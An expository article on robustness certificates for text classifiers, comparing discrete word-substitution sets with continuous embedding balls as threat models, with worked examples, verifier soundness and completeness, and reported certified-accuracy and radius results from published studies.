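# Discrete word substitutions and continuous embedding balls as threat models for certifying text classifiers

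## What a robustness certificate for text guarantees

A text classifier assigns a label to a piece of writing, such as "positive" or "negative" to a film review or "spam" to an email. A robustness certificate is a proof that the classifier's label stays the same for every input in a stated set of altered inputs. Researchers call that set the threat model, and for text they usually define it in one of two ways. A substitution set lists, for each word of the text, the words that may replace it. An embedding ball contains all vectors within a chosen distance of the vector the model uses to represent a word, and most of those vectors do not correspond to any word.

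Researchers want proofs of robustness because changing a few words can flip a classifier's label. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) took a film review that complained of terrible acting, a terrible plot and a terrible choice of actors. Their sentiment model classified it as negative with 78.0% confidence. After they changed "terrible" to "horrific" or "horrifying", "considered" to "regarded" and "kids" to "youngsters", the model classified it as positive with 59.8% confidence.

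### From words to class scores

A neural network computes with numbers, so a text classifier first looks up an embedding for each word, which is a fixed-length list of numbers, or vector. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) starts with vectors of 300 numbers per word from GloVe, a published collection of word vectors. The network then passes the vectors through a sequence of layers. In the standard form described in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019), each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of learned weights, adds a learned constant and applies a simple nonlinear function, often ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.

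The simplest model that Jia and colleagues tested averages the word vectors of a review and feeds the average to a two-layer network, which outputs a single score. The sign of the score gives the label. A classifier with more than two classes outputs one score per class and picks the highest. A proof then depends on the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the score of an incorrect class.

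An invented example with two-dimensional embeddings illustrates these steps. The text is the single word "good", and the allowed substitutes are "great" and "fine". The model's score is 1.5 − x + y, where x and y are the embedding's coordinates. A positive score means positive sentiment.

| Word | Embedding (x, y) | Score | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | (0, 0) | 1.5 | original word |
| great | (2, 1) | 0.5 | allowed substitute |
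| fine | (1, 2) | 2.5 | allowed substitute |
| bad | (1, −1) | −0.5 | not allowed |

The model classifies all four words correctly. "Bad" is √2 ≈ 1.41 from "good", while "great" and "fine" are both √5 ≈ 2.24 away. Real embeddings can also place "bad" near "good". *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2016) lists "bad" as the third-nearest neighbour of "good" in its baseline model for film reviews, after "great" and "decent". "Good" and "bad" are adjectives that go with the same nouns, and embeddings learned by predicting words in context pick up grammatical role more readily than sentiment.

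### Proof and search

Three small sums are enough to certify the invented text, because its substitution set has only three members and their scores, 1.5, 0.5 and 2.5, are all positive. This kind of check soon becomes infeasible as texts get longer. Under the substitution lists of Jia and colleagues, the median film review has 10³¹ variants. A proof then has to bound the lowest score over the whole set without computing each member's score.

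An attack searches the set for a member that flips the label. Finding one disproves robustness, but failing to find one does not prove it, because a time-limited search can miss a member that would flip the label. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, describe attacks as overestimating and verification as underestimating the same quantity, which for text is the share of test texts on which the model is right throughout the set. The upper bound is accuracy under attack, the share of texts that the model still classifies correctly after the search. The lower bound is certified accuracy, the share that the model classifies correctly and for which a proof of robustness succeeds.

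Jia and colleagues measured accuracy under attack and certified accuracy on 1,000 reviews from IMDB, a standard sentiment dataset. A convolutional network with normal training scored 7.9% under attack and 0.1% certified. The same type of network trained for certification scored 75.0% and 74.2%, so its true accuracy under the worst allowed substitutions is known to within one percentage point on those reviews. A third network, trained on extra copies of the reviews with random substitutions, scored 35.2% and 0.3%, and its true figure lies between the two. A stronger attack might find more errors, or the proof method might be too coarse for a network trained this way, but the two figures are not enough to determine which.

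A certificate holds regardless of the attacker's skill or knowledge, because the proof covers every input in the certified set, however the attacker finds it. Alzantot and colleagues assumed an attacker who can only submit texts and read the predictions and confidence scores. According to Li and colleagues, most work on certification assumes an attacker who knows the network's architecture and every weight. Defences supported only by tests lack this guarantee, and Li and colleagues note that sophisticated attackers can often adapt and break them.

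The certificate covers only texts in the set, and it proves only that the model gives them all the same label. Whether they should share a label is an assumption built into the substitution list. If someone adds "bad" to the substitutes for "good", the model in the table fails certification because it is right about "bad", and any model that passed would have to misjudge one of the two words. Alzantot and colleagues checked the assumption by showing 100 of their altered reviews to 20 volunteers, and 92.3% of the answers matched the original label. Some of the mismatches may reflect ordinary disagreement about film reviews. The check covered only texts that their attack had selected, a tiny fraction of the combinations the word lists allow.

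### The substitution set

Write the text as x = x₁, …, xₙ. For each position i, let S(x, i) be a finite set of words that includes xᵢ itself. Jia and colleagues define the threat model as all texts that take one word from each of these sets:

B(x) = { x̃ : x̃ᵢ ∈ S(x, i) for every i }

This is a product set, so every position may change at once, and the choice at one position does not restrict the choice at another. The number of texts is the product of the list sizes. For example, a three-word text with lists of 3, 1 and 4 entries has 12 variants, including the original. The notation S(x, i) lets the list depend on the whole text, so a word may count as a substitute in one sentence but not in another. Some threat models add a substitution budget, which caps the number of words an attacker may replace in one text.

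The form of the guarantee comes from word-replacement attacks. Attacks on images make many changes too small to see. Alzantot and colleagues argued that this does not carry over to text, which consists of discrete words and where readers can see every change. Their attack therefore swaps whole words. It picks a word at random and collects its near neighbours in a set of word vectors that the researchers had adjusted so that neighbours tend to be synonyms. It keeps the candidates that a language model scores highest in that context and inserts the one that most raises the score of the wrong label. A genetic algorithm repeats this for up to 20 rounds, breeding new texts from the most successful altered ones.

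The attack flipped the label of 97% of 1,000 correctly classified film reviews while altering at most 20% of the words. On a second task, in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the attack succeeded on 70% of 500 examples with a cap of 25%. Those sentences average nine words, so an attacker has fewer words to alter.

Jia and colleagues then fixed the candidate words in advance, based on the original text, which made it possible to prove properties of the attack's whole search space. Researchers are still developing attacks. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) presents GAversary, which also uses GloVe vectors to guide its search for replacement words.

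### The embedding ball

The other threat model describes changes to vectors and makes no mention of words. Let v₁, …, vₙ be the embeddings of the words in the text and P the set of positions that may change. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, who certify the type of network behind today's language models, use the set

{ (u₁, …, uₙ) : ‖uᵢ − vᵢ‖ₚ ≤ ε for i in P, and uᵢ = vᵢ for every other i }

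Here ε is the radius, and p sets the norm used to measure distance. With p = 2 the distance is straight-line distance, with p = 1 it is the sum of the absolute differences in all coordinates, and with p = ∞ it is the largest absolute difference in any one coordinate. In two dimensions, the balls are a disc, a diamond and a square, respectively. Each position in P has its own ball of radius ε. A certificate must prove that the margin between the correct class and the other stays above zero for every combination of vectors from these balls. The certified radius is the largest ε for which a method can prove this.

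Researchers borrowed the embedding ball from image verification. An image is already a vector of pixel values, and Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) observe in *NLP Verification* that every point in that space corresponds to a valid image. A small ball around an image therefore naturally describes changes that should not matter. However, the points between two words' embeddings are normally all off-vocabulary, meaning that they are not the embedding of any word.

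Miyato and colleagues brought such perturbations to text classification as a training method. At each training step they shifted the embeddings of a text by a bounded amount in the direction that most increased the model's error, and trained the model to classify both the original and the shifted text correctly. Unlike Shi and colleagues, they applied a single ε to all word vectors of the text joined into one long vector, so a large shift in one word leaves less for the rest. The error rate on IMDB fell from 7.39% to 6.21%, and to 5.91% with a variant that can also learn from unlabelled reviews. They had to normalize the embeddings first, because a model could otherwise make any fixed radius harmless by learning vectors with very large norms. A value of ε is therefore hard to interpret unless the scale of the embeddings is known.

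"Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification" proposes the embedding ball only as regularization, to stabilize the classifier so that it does better on new texts. The paper describes its method as "no longer intended as a defense against an adversary", because the shifted vector matches no word and an attacker presumably has no access to the embedding layer. Anyone who uses the ball as a threat model therefore needs a different justification for it.

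Researchers have since used both forms. Casadio and colleagues list nine earlier deterministic methods, of which four certify balls and five certify changes to words or characters. The seven sampling-based methods in their survey all handle changes to words, and one also handles changes to characters.

### Hulls, boxes and the containment rule

We can compare the two threat models by replacing each word in the substitution set with its embedding. Each position in the text then has a finite set of points, and we can ask which continuous regions contain these sets.

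The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex region that contains them. A region is convex if it contains the straight segment between any two of its points. The hull consists of all weighted averages of the points, with nonnegative weights that add up to one. The box is the smallest region around the points with sides parallel to the axes, so in each coordinate it runs from the lowest value among the points to the highest. For "good", "great" and "fine", the hull is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 1) and (1, 2), which has an area of 1.5. The box is the square from 0 to 2 in both coordinates, which has an area of 4. "Bad" lies outside both because its second coordinate is −1.

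The hull and the box are both relaxations, larger sets that replace the original one because they are easier to compute with. The hull fits more closely, but Casadio and colleagues consider it infeasible to compute with sufficient precision in high dimensions. A box needs only two numbers per coordinate, so it is the natural starting point for methods that propagate intervals through a network.

A relaxation B of a set A contains every member of A, so the lowest score over B cannot be higher than the lowest score over A. A proof that all scores in B are positive is therefore also a proof for A. If some score in B is not positive, all scores in A may still be positive, because the low score may come from a member that A lacks. In the table, the lowest score over "good", "great" and "fine" is 0.5, which also proves the claim for "good" and "great" alone. The lowest score over all four words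 is −0.5, which by itself does not show whether the three allowed words all have positive scores.

A certificate for a set of perturbed texts also covers every subset of it. A certificate for B(x), where every word may change, therefore covers an attacker who uses the same substitution lists but may replace only a fifth of the words. A certificate for embedding balls covers a substitution set if, at each position, the embeddings of all substitutes lie inside the certified region. If one substitute lies outside, the certificate does not cover texts that contain it.

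### What a verifier's answer means

A verifier is a program that takes a network, a set of inputs and a claim about the outputs, and returns "holds", "violated" or "unknown". Liu and colleagues call it sound if the claim is true whenever the answer is "holds". They call it complete if it never returns "unknown" and if "violated" is always correct. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks (2022)* describes soundness as ruling out missed violations and completeness as ruling out false alarms. A certificate requires only soundness, but completeness affects how to interpret a failure to certify. If a complete verifier cannot certify a text, the input set contains a counterexample, whereas an incomplete verifier may fail because its approximation is too loose.

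Incomplete verifiers exist because finding the exact smallest margin over a ball is NP-hard, even for a simple ReLU network, and no known method is fast in every case. Shi and colleagues therefore compute a lower bound on the margin. If the true minimum is 0.5, a lower bound of 0.2 proves that the model is robust over the ball, but a lower bound of −0.1 proves nothing, even though the model is robust.

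Randomized smoothing also weakens the guarantee. It classifies by majority vote over random variants of the input, and its certificate applies to that voting classifier and is probabilistic. Li and colleagues give the example of a method that has at least a 99.9% chance of not certifying a non-robust input, which leaves up to a 0.1% chance of falsely certifying it.

For text, it also matters that a verifier is complete only relative to the set in the query. Given the box around a list of substitutes, a complete verifier may return a vector with a negative score, which is a counterexample to the claim about the box. But if that vector is off-vocabulary, no text produces it, and whether the classifier is robust to the word substitutions remains open.

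A verifier can also have bugs in its code even if its method is sound. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the annual competition's scoring rules reflect this risk. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earned 10 points, "unknown" earned none, and a wrong answer lost 150. Two of the benchmarks served to expose wrong answers. Every instance in SoundnessBench has a counterexample, some of which standard attacks struggle to find, so a claimed proof probably indicates a bug. SAT ReLU encodes 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable logical formulas as networks, and the right answer to each is known beforehand.

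Each query in the competition is a search for a counterexample, so "unsat" means robust and "sat" means that a counterexample exists. How much "unsat" guarantees depends on the tool that returns it. SobolBox, one of the seven ranked entries, bases that answer on sampling, and its own description calls the result "high-confidence but unsound".

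## Writing the guarantee as a list of allowed word substitutions

Nobody can certify robustness to "synonyms" in general, because a proof needs a definite set of texts. *Building Robust Natural Language Processing Systems* (Jia, 2020) gives the example of the text "amazing movie", where an attacker may replace "amazing" with "great" or "outstanding" and "movie" with "film" or "drama". Each word has three options, counting the original, so the set has nine texts and can be written out in full. A reader who objects that not every movie is a drama can remove "drama" from the list, which leaves six texts.

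The main advantage of the discrete form is that a reader can inspect and dispute every member of the set. For real texts, a program builds the lists, so the reader also needs to know exactly how it builds them.

### Choices that fix the set

Candidate substitutions for a word are often its neighbours in a space of word vectors, and researchers have to decide which neighbours are close enough. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) accepts every word whose cosine similarity to the original is at least 0.8 (two vectors that point in the same direction have a similarity of 1). This rule is symmetric, so if "film" is on the list for "movie", then "movie" is on the list for "film". Taking a fixed number of nearest neighbours, such as eight, does not guarantee symmetry, because a word's eighth-nearest neighbour may have eight other words closer to it.

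Most procedures then filter the candidates. *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* (2021) starts from the lists that Jia and colleagues published. It keeps a substitute only if it has the same part of speech as the original word and raises the text's perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under a language model, by at most a quarter. For a dataset of yes/no questions about a passage, the attacker also may not change any word in the passage that is a content word in the question. Two results that use the same synonym dictionary can therefore cover different sets of texts.

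A list of allowed substitutes can apply to a word wherever it occurs or only to one position in one text. Ye and colleagues use the first kind, a single synonym table. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, show how such a table can fail with the sentence "I highly recommend it". WordNet, a lexical database, lists "commend" as a synonym of "recommend" in the sense of expressing a good opinion, and "urge" and "advocate" in the sense of pushing for something. A table that ignores context merges these senses and allows "I highly urge it". Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 word replacements made in news texts by an attack that uses WordNet this way. The attack used a synonym for the wrong sense in 75.4% of them and for the right sense in 20.2%.

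Researchers also have to decide whether an attacker may replace the same word more than once. Jia and colleagues considered making a model robust by giving the same vector to all words connected by a chain of neighbours. They found that 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary would end up in one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Because a chain of close neighbours can connect words with opposite meanings, a guarantee that allowed unlimited chaining would be useless for sentiment analysis.

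The last choice is the substitution budget. Ye and colleagues include a budget R in their definition but mostly set it to the length of the text, which removes the limit. *CluCERT* (2025), which certifies large language models, instead computes the number of replaced words up to which the certificate holds for each text. It calls this number the certified radius, which is a count of words, not a distance in embedding space.

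### The lists of Jia and colleagues

For each word w, Jia and colleagues define N(w) as those of its eight nearest neighbours in a "counter-fitted" vector space that lie within a distance threshold. Counter-fitting adjusts existing word vectors to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. Jia and colleagues use this space only to build the lists, and their classifiers use different vectors.

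A language model then filters the neighbours by context. A candidate w̃ from N(xᵢ) enters the list S(x, i) if

log P(xᵢ₋₆, …, xᵢ₋₁, w̃, xᵢ₊₁, …, xᵢ₊₆) ≥ log P(xᵢ₋₆, …, xᵢ₊₆) − 5

Here P is the probability the language model assigns to the word and the six words on either side. If the logarithm is natural, the threshold rule allows a substitute to make the passage up to about 148 times less probable. Jia and colleagues present this rule as part of the earlier attack by Alzantot and colleagues, but the paper on that attack describes keeping the four highest-scoring candidates. The two rules can produce different lists, so anyone reproducing a certificate needs to know which one the code applies.

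Jia and colleagues made three changes to the earlier procedure:

- They compute all lists once, from the original text, and allow at most one replacement per position. Alzantot and colleagues' attack replaces one word at a time and recomputes the neighbours and language-model scores from the current altered text. One substitution can therefore allow or rule out others, which makes the set hard to define. The attack can also replace the same word repeatedly, so that the meaning drifts.
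- They use a faster language model, which lets them check six words on either side of a substitute instead of one.
- They apply the language-model filter only at test time. During training the classifier has to cope with every word in N(w), so that it does not specialize in the choices of one language model.

The first change gives the set its product form. Its drawback is that the filter checks each substitute next to the original words, although the attacker may change those words too. The filter also lets some odd substitutes through. Jia and colleagues print altered reviews that their normally trained network misclassified. One of them changes "the three leads were all good actors" to "the three leads was all good actors" and "badly written" to "desperately written".

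*Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) and *S-GBT* (2026) use a simpler definition. They allow the word at any position to be replaced by one of its k nearest words within a set distance, without a context filter.

| Work | Candidates | Filter | Lists depend on | Repeated replacement | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzantot and colleagues | 8 nearest, within distance 0.5 | 4 best language-model scores | current altered text | yes | 20% of words (reviews), 25% (entailment) |
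| Jia and colleagues | 8 nearest, within a threshold | limited drop in language-model score | original text | no | none |
| Ye and colleagues | cosine similarity of at least 0.8 | none | the word alone | no | R, usually the whole text |
| *S-GBT* | k nearest, within a threshold | none | the word alone | no | none |

### How fast the set grows

Without a budget, ten positions with five options each, counting the original word, give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 texts. The IMDB reviews that Jia and colleagues used have a median of 10³¹ possible texts per review and a maximum of 10²⁷¹. With nine options each, 33 positions are enough to exceed that median.

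A budget slows this growth considerably. With n positions, k substitutes at each and a budget of R, an attacker first chooses which r positions to change and then picks one of k substitutes for each. The number of texts is the sum of C(n, r) · kʳ for r from 0 to R, where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r positions out of n. For 30 positions, 8 substitutes each and a budget of 2, this gives

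1 + 30 · 8 + 435 · 64 = 1 + 240 + 27,840 = 28,081

A computer can run a classifier on all of these texts, and doing so would itself be a proof. A budget of 3 raises the number of texts to 2,106,801, and without a budget it is 9³⁰, or about 4 × 10²⁸.

A person checking the threat model has much less to read, because the lists in this example contain only 240 substitutes in total, with or without a budget. However, reading the substitutes one at a time does not always show their combined effect. Several substitutes that each slightly weaken a review's praise may together make it lukewarm. A budget limits how far such small shifts can add up.

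### What the certificate promises

A certificate for a correctly classified text guarantees that the classifier will still give the text its correct label, whichever listed substitutes an attacker combines. If there is a budget, the guarantee covers only attacks that replace at most R words.

The certificate does not cover synonyms missing from the list, paraphrases, added or deleted words, or misspellings. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, argue that this is a serious weakness because defenders cannot know which synonyms an attacker will use. Some attacks draw on tables with up to 50 synonyms per word, some generate candidates with a language model, and others misspell words, writing "fo0tba1l" for "football".

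The objection is a sound warning about real attackers, but it does not make a certificate false, and longer lists can cover more substitutions. Ye and colleagues mention the simple option of adding the unknown-word token to every list. If a model replaces every word outside its vocabulary with this token, this entry covers all misspellings the model does not recognize, but not unlisted synonyms that are in the vocabulary.

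Zeng and colleagues drop the list and certify against arbitrary changes to a small number of words. For over half of the texts in a news dataset, they can certify that the prediction stays the same under any change to five words. But five arbitrary changes can turn a sports headline into a business headline, and then the label should change. Their definition of an adversarial text therefore requires that the correct label stay the same, which they say people should judge. This means that people still have to decide which changes are acceptable, but without a list to refer to.

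### Missing synonyms and wrong entries

If a substitution list omits a word that belongs on it, the certificate is still true but covers less than a reader may assume. Such gaps are common in the lists of Jia and colleagues, where 24,389 of the 50,000 words have no neighbours, so an attacker cannot replace them. Words outside this vocabulary have no substitutes either, and Jia and colleagues noticed that training for certification strongly encourages a model to base its predictions on them. That would raise certified accuracy without making the model robust in general, so for IMDB they deleted these words from the input. The same incentive presumably remains for words in the vocabulary that have no neighbours.

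Lists written by people also have gaps. *Lexical Substitution is not Synonym Substitution* (2025) examined cases in which none of its method's top three suggestions matched a benchmark's reference answers, and found that many of the suggestions fit the context well. In two examples from its survey, 90.9% and 86.4% of respondents preferred the method's suggestions to the reference answers, but the survey as a whole found no clear majority preference. Even a careful list will therefore leave room for disagreement.

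Replacing a word with a non-synonym can also leave the correct label unchanged. *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (2020) describes a science and technology news item that a classifier relabeled "World" when "China" replaced "U.S.". The main topic was still science and technology, yet no synonym list would contain this pair. The paper also proves that some texts keep their predicted label when any one word is replaced by any other. In effect, each word's list is then the whole vocabulary and the budget is one substitution. These lists omit no substitute, but the guarantee makes sense only for texts in which no single word determines the correct label.

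The opposite error is an entry that changes the correct label. Whether an entry does so depends on the task. In a film review, replacing "good" with "best" leaves positive sentiment positive. In an entailment task, a model classifies whether a hypothesis follows from a premise. The premise "The girl is wearing her good shoes" entails "The girl has her good shoes on" but not "The girl has her best shoes on", since she may own a better pair. A model could then pass certification only if it misclassified one of the two versions, as with "bad" on the list for "good".

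Even replacing a word with a more general or more specific one can change an entailment label. *Decomposing Natural Logic Inferences in Neural NLI* (2021) explains that the effect depends on both the relation between the two words and the surrounding sentence. "I ate apples" entails "I ate fruit", but "I did not eat fruit" entails "I did not eat apples". A substitution list that seems safe for sentiment analysis therefore needs a separate check before anyone uses it for entailment. Jia and colleagues built their lists the same way for both tasks, though for entailment they allowed substitutions only in the hypothesis.

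Human judgements are consistent with this. In *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), people gave the original and altered texts the same label for 92% of film reviews but only 85% of entailment examples. The paper used 100 altered texts per task and attacked a different model in each, so the difference may not come from the task alone.

Neighbour lists also contain many words that are not synonyms. Chiang and Lee looked up the 30 nearest counter-fitted neighbours of words that an attack had replaced. On average, 0.22 of the 30 were synonyms in the right sense, 1.01 were synonyms in another sense, 1.55 were other forms of the same word and none were antonyms. The other 27.22 fell into none of these groups. These figures do not carry over directly to lists of eight neighbours with a distance threshold, and Chiang and Lee identified synonyms using WordNet, which is incomplete. Substituting an unrelated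 word also may not change the correct label. Most readers would still take "I highly urge it" as praise, even though the sentence is strange. Including such a word in the list makes certification harder but does not make the certificate wrong.

Whether researchers find the harmful entries depends on what they ask people. Alzantot and colleagues asked volunteers how similar the original and altered reviews were, and the average answer was 2.23 on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) objects that people may call two sentences similar because they differ in only a few words, and proposes asking whether the change preserves the meaning. For a certificate, asking which label the altered text should have is more direct. Zeng and colleagues would reject an altered text if annotators choose a different label or cannot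 decide.

If a reader shows that an entry in the list is wrong, the researchers can delete it, and an existing certificate still holds for the altered texts that the shorter list allows. A text that failed certification may have failed because of that entry, so it is worth retrying with the shorter list. Adding a missing synonym requires a new proof.

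## Writing the guarantee as a ball around word embeddings

Someone who certifies an embedding ball does not have to write a word list. They choose which positions in the text may change, a norm and a radius, and these three choices define the set exactly. The definition does not show which texts the set contains, though, and that is usually what a reader of the certificate wants to know. Finding out takes four steps:

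1. Choose the positions that may change.
2. Choose the norm.
3. Find the largest radius at which the verifier succeeds, usually by binary search, which halves the range of candidate radii at each attempt.
4. For each chosen position, compute the distance from the original word's embedding to that of every other word in the vocabulary, and list the words within the radius.

The lists from the last step form a substitution set, and the certificate covers every text formed by taking one entry from each list. Making the lists takes little compute, only 15 million subtractions per position for a vocabulary of 50,000 words and 300 numbers per embedding.

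Many transformers complicate this step because they split rare words into pieces, called tokens, and give each token its own embedding. An embedding ball keeps the number of vectors fixed. If the original word is one token and its synonym is two, the synonym lies outside the ball at any radius.

### A ball that contains one word

In the invented example from the first section, the text is "good", its embedding is (0, 0), and the score is 1.5 − x + y. The score falls fastest along (1, −1), dropping by √2 per unit of straight-line distance. The lowest score in a ball of radius ε with p = 2 is therefore 1.5 − √2 · ε. This is positive for ε below 1.5/√2 ≈ 1.06, and the point (0.75, −0.75), at exactly that distance, has a score of zero. This limit is exact, so no verifier could certify a larger ball.

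The same calculation works for any linear score w · u + b and any norm. Over a ball of radius ε around v, the lowest score is

w · v + b − ε‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

For p = 1 the formula uses the largest absolute weight (q = ∞), and for p = ∞ it uses the sum of the absolute weights (q = 1). The weights in the example are −1 and 1, which gives these radii:

| Norm | Exact certified radius | Distance to "bad" | Distance to "great" and "fine" |
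|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| p = 2 | 1.06 | 1.41 | 2.24 |
| p = ∞ | 0.75 | 1 | 2 |

In all three norms, "good" is the only word in the ball, so the ball certificate covers neither of the allowed substitutes, although the model classifies both correctly. Among real texts, it guarantees the prediction only for the original. It also covers points in the ball that match no word, which may or may not be worth covering for their own sake.

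### Two limits on the radius

To replace a list of allowed substitutes, a ball must have a radius at least as large as the distance to the farthest substitute, or the certificate would not cover the whole list. The radius must also be smaller than the distance to the nearest word that should change the label, because otherwise only an inaccurate model could pass certification.

No radius works in the example, because it would have to be at least 2.24 and less than 1.41. A tighter verifier or a more robust classifier on the same embeddings would not help, because the conflict comes from the positions of the words. The researcher has to change the embeddings or the shape of the region, for instance to the triangle formed by "good", "great" and "fine", which leaves out "bad".

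A small change to the embeddings can bring both substitutes inside the ball. Suppose "great" moves from (2, 1) to (1, 0) and "fine" moves from (1, 2) to (0, 1). The difference between each word's coordinates stays the same, so the unchanged formula still gives them scores of 0.5 and 2.5. Both are now at distance 1 from "good", within the certified radius, which is still 1.06, while "bad" remains outside at 1.41. The two models give every word the same score, but the ball proves robustness to the substitutions only for the model with the changed embeddings.

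Real embeddings can have the same problem as the original example. In the baseline model of Miyato and colleagues, a ball around "good" that reaches its fourth-nearest neighbour also contains "bad". La Malfa and colleagues note in *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* that an embedding trained together with a sentiment classifier tends to group words by sentiment instead of context, so "good" ends up near "better" and "nice".

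Counter-fitting also helps with the second condition, and Chiang and Lee found no antonyms among the counter-fitted neighbours they examined. But they also found few synonyms there, so a ball large enough to include a word's synonyms may contain many unrelated words.

These findings do not establish how often antonyms lie closer than synonyms across a whole vocabulary. The importance of that rate would also depend on the task. Replacing "good" with "bad" can reverse the sentiment of a short review, but it does not change the topic of a sports report. For a topic classifier, the nearest word that should change the label may be much farther away than the nearest antonym.

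A radius that makes sense when only one position can change may be too large when all positions can. A long positive review may still be positive after one "good" becomes "bad", but not after every word of praise becomes its opposite.

Using a single radius for all positions creates another difficulty. Suppose the farthest synonym of one word is at distance 2 and the nearest word that should change the label is at 3, while for another word these distances are 0.5 and 1. Each word has a workable range of radii, but no radius works for both. The definition of the ball could allow a different radius at each position, but then there would be more choices to justify.

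### Comparing radii

A model's certified radius can grow without the model becoming more robust. Suppose a researcher multiplies all embeddings by a constant c and divides the first layer's weights by c. Since (W/c)(cv) = Wv, the first layer's output and the model's predictions stay the same, but the distances between words and the certified radius both grow by a factor of c. With c = 10, "bad" in the original example moves to (10, −10), the score becomes 1.5 − 0.1x + 0.1y, and the certified radius rises from 1.06 to 10.6. A transformer uses the embeddings in several places, but the researcher can get the same effect by dividing each embedding by c immediately after looking it up.

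The ratio of the certified radius to the distance of a particular word does not depend on c. For "bad" it is 0.75 before and after the change. La Malfa and colleagues instead divide radii by the diameter of the embedding space, the largest distance between any two points in it. This also cancels c, but it does not make radii fully comparable, because a model's designer can stretch or compress the space in a single direction, as in the example when "great" and "fine" were moved.

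Radii in different norms are not directly comparable either. A ball with p = ∞ and radius ε includes the corner where every coordinate has shifted by ε. The straight-line distance from the centre to that corner is ε√d, where d is the number of coordinates. With 300 coordinates, it is about 17ε.

Shi and colleagues certified a one-layer transformer on restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, with average radii of 1.809 for p = 1, 0.483 for p = 2 and 0.043 for p = ∞. With vectors of d = 256 numbers, the corners of the p = ∞ ball are 0.043 · √256 ≈ 0.69 from the centre, farther than the radius for p = 2. At equal radius, the p = ∞ ball contains the other two, so a certificate for it also covers them. A certificate for p = 2 covers the p = ∞ ball only if the p = 2 radius is at least √d times the p = ∞ radius.

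La Malfa and colleagues apply the radius to the joined vector of all changed words, not to each word separately. This also affects comparisons, because if four words each move by ε with p = 2, the joined vector moves by 2ε.

### The maximal safe radius

La Malfa and colleagues define the maximal safe radius of a text as the distance in embedding space to the nearest point that the model classifies differently. In the example it is 1.06. For a neural network, they compute lower and upper bounds on the radius. The certified lower bound comes from two existing tools, CNN-Cert for convolutional networks and POPQORN for recurrent ones. The distance to any word replacement that changes the prediction is an upper bound, so they search for such replacements among the 1,000 or 10,000 nearest words, keeping only those whose part of speech fits.

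The two bounds divide the vocabulary into zones. In the paper's illustration, "odd" lies within the certified distance of "strange", so replacing "strange" with "odd" provably leaves the prediction unchanged. "Timeless" lies between the bounds, so the method does not determine whether substituting it would change the prediction.

This middle zone is often very wide. For a model trained on short film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) with 50-dimensional GloVe embeddings, the average lower bound for one changed word was 0.007 of the diameter and the average upper bound was 0.646, about 90 times as large. Part of the gap arises because the researchers used the full diameter as the upper bound whenever their search found no successful replacement.

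The size of the embeddings has a large effect on the lower bound. The table shows averages over 100 SST texts for convolutional networks whose embeddings were trained together with the classifier, as fractions of the diameter for p = 2:

| Numbers per embedding | Average lower bound |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.278 |
| 10 | 0.141 |
| 25 | 0.023 |
| 50 | 0.004 |
| 100 | 0.002 |

La Malfa and colleagues conclude that models with small embeddings are more robust, and report the same trend in their search for harmful replacements. Counter-fitting raised the lower bounds for small embeddings, sometimes doubling them, but helped less with large ones. The researchers also caution that a single distance in large GloVe embeddings does not retain enough information to show how relevant a change is. A correct radius can therefore be a poor guide to which replacements it covers.

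For some long film reviews and small embeddings, the lower bound for a word was larger than the diameter, so the ball contained the entire vocabulary. This is how the paper proves that some texts withstand every single-word replacement. The fourth step of the procedure also needs no distance calculations in this case.

The paper's conclusion that recurrent networks are less robust to changes in the first words of a text needs more caution. La Malfa and colleagues infer this from the certified radii, which were smallest for those words. A recurrent network processes one word at a time, so a change to the first word passes through every later step. But the verifier's approximations pass through the same steps and can accumulate, which would also make the lower bounds smaller. The lower bounds alone cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

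### The first transformer radii

Shi and colleagues describe their method as the first for verifying transformers. It bounds every number inside the network from below and above by linear functions of the vectors that may change. The final lower bound on the margin is also linear, so the formula from the example gives its minimum over the ball.

The approximation errors come from the nonlinear steps. Attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different positions, is especially difficult because it multiplies two numbers that may both depend on the changed words. If x is at least a and y is at least b, then (x − a)(y − b) cannot be negative, which gives the linear bound

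xy ≥ bx + ay − ab

When x and y both range from −1 to 1, this becomes xy ≥ −x − y − 1. The bound is exact at x = y = −1, but at x = y = 1 it is −3, while the product is 1. Later layers build on these bounds, so the errors grow with depth.

Shi and colleagues also looked for the nearest word that changes the prediction, by trying the whole vocabulary at each position. Their averages over 10 correctly classified test texts, for one changed position and p = 2, were:

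| Dataset | Layers | Certified radius | Nearest label-changing word | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | 0.483 | 1.005 | 48% |
| Yelp | 2 | 0.149 | 1.103 | 14% |
| Yelp | 3 | 0.072 | 1.090 | 7% |
| SST | 1 | 0.454 | 0.658 | 69% |
| SST | 2 | 0.315 | 0.628 | 50% |
| SST | 3 | 0.173 | 0.590 | 29% |

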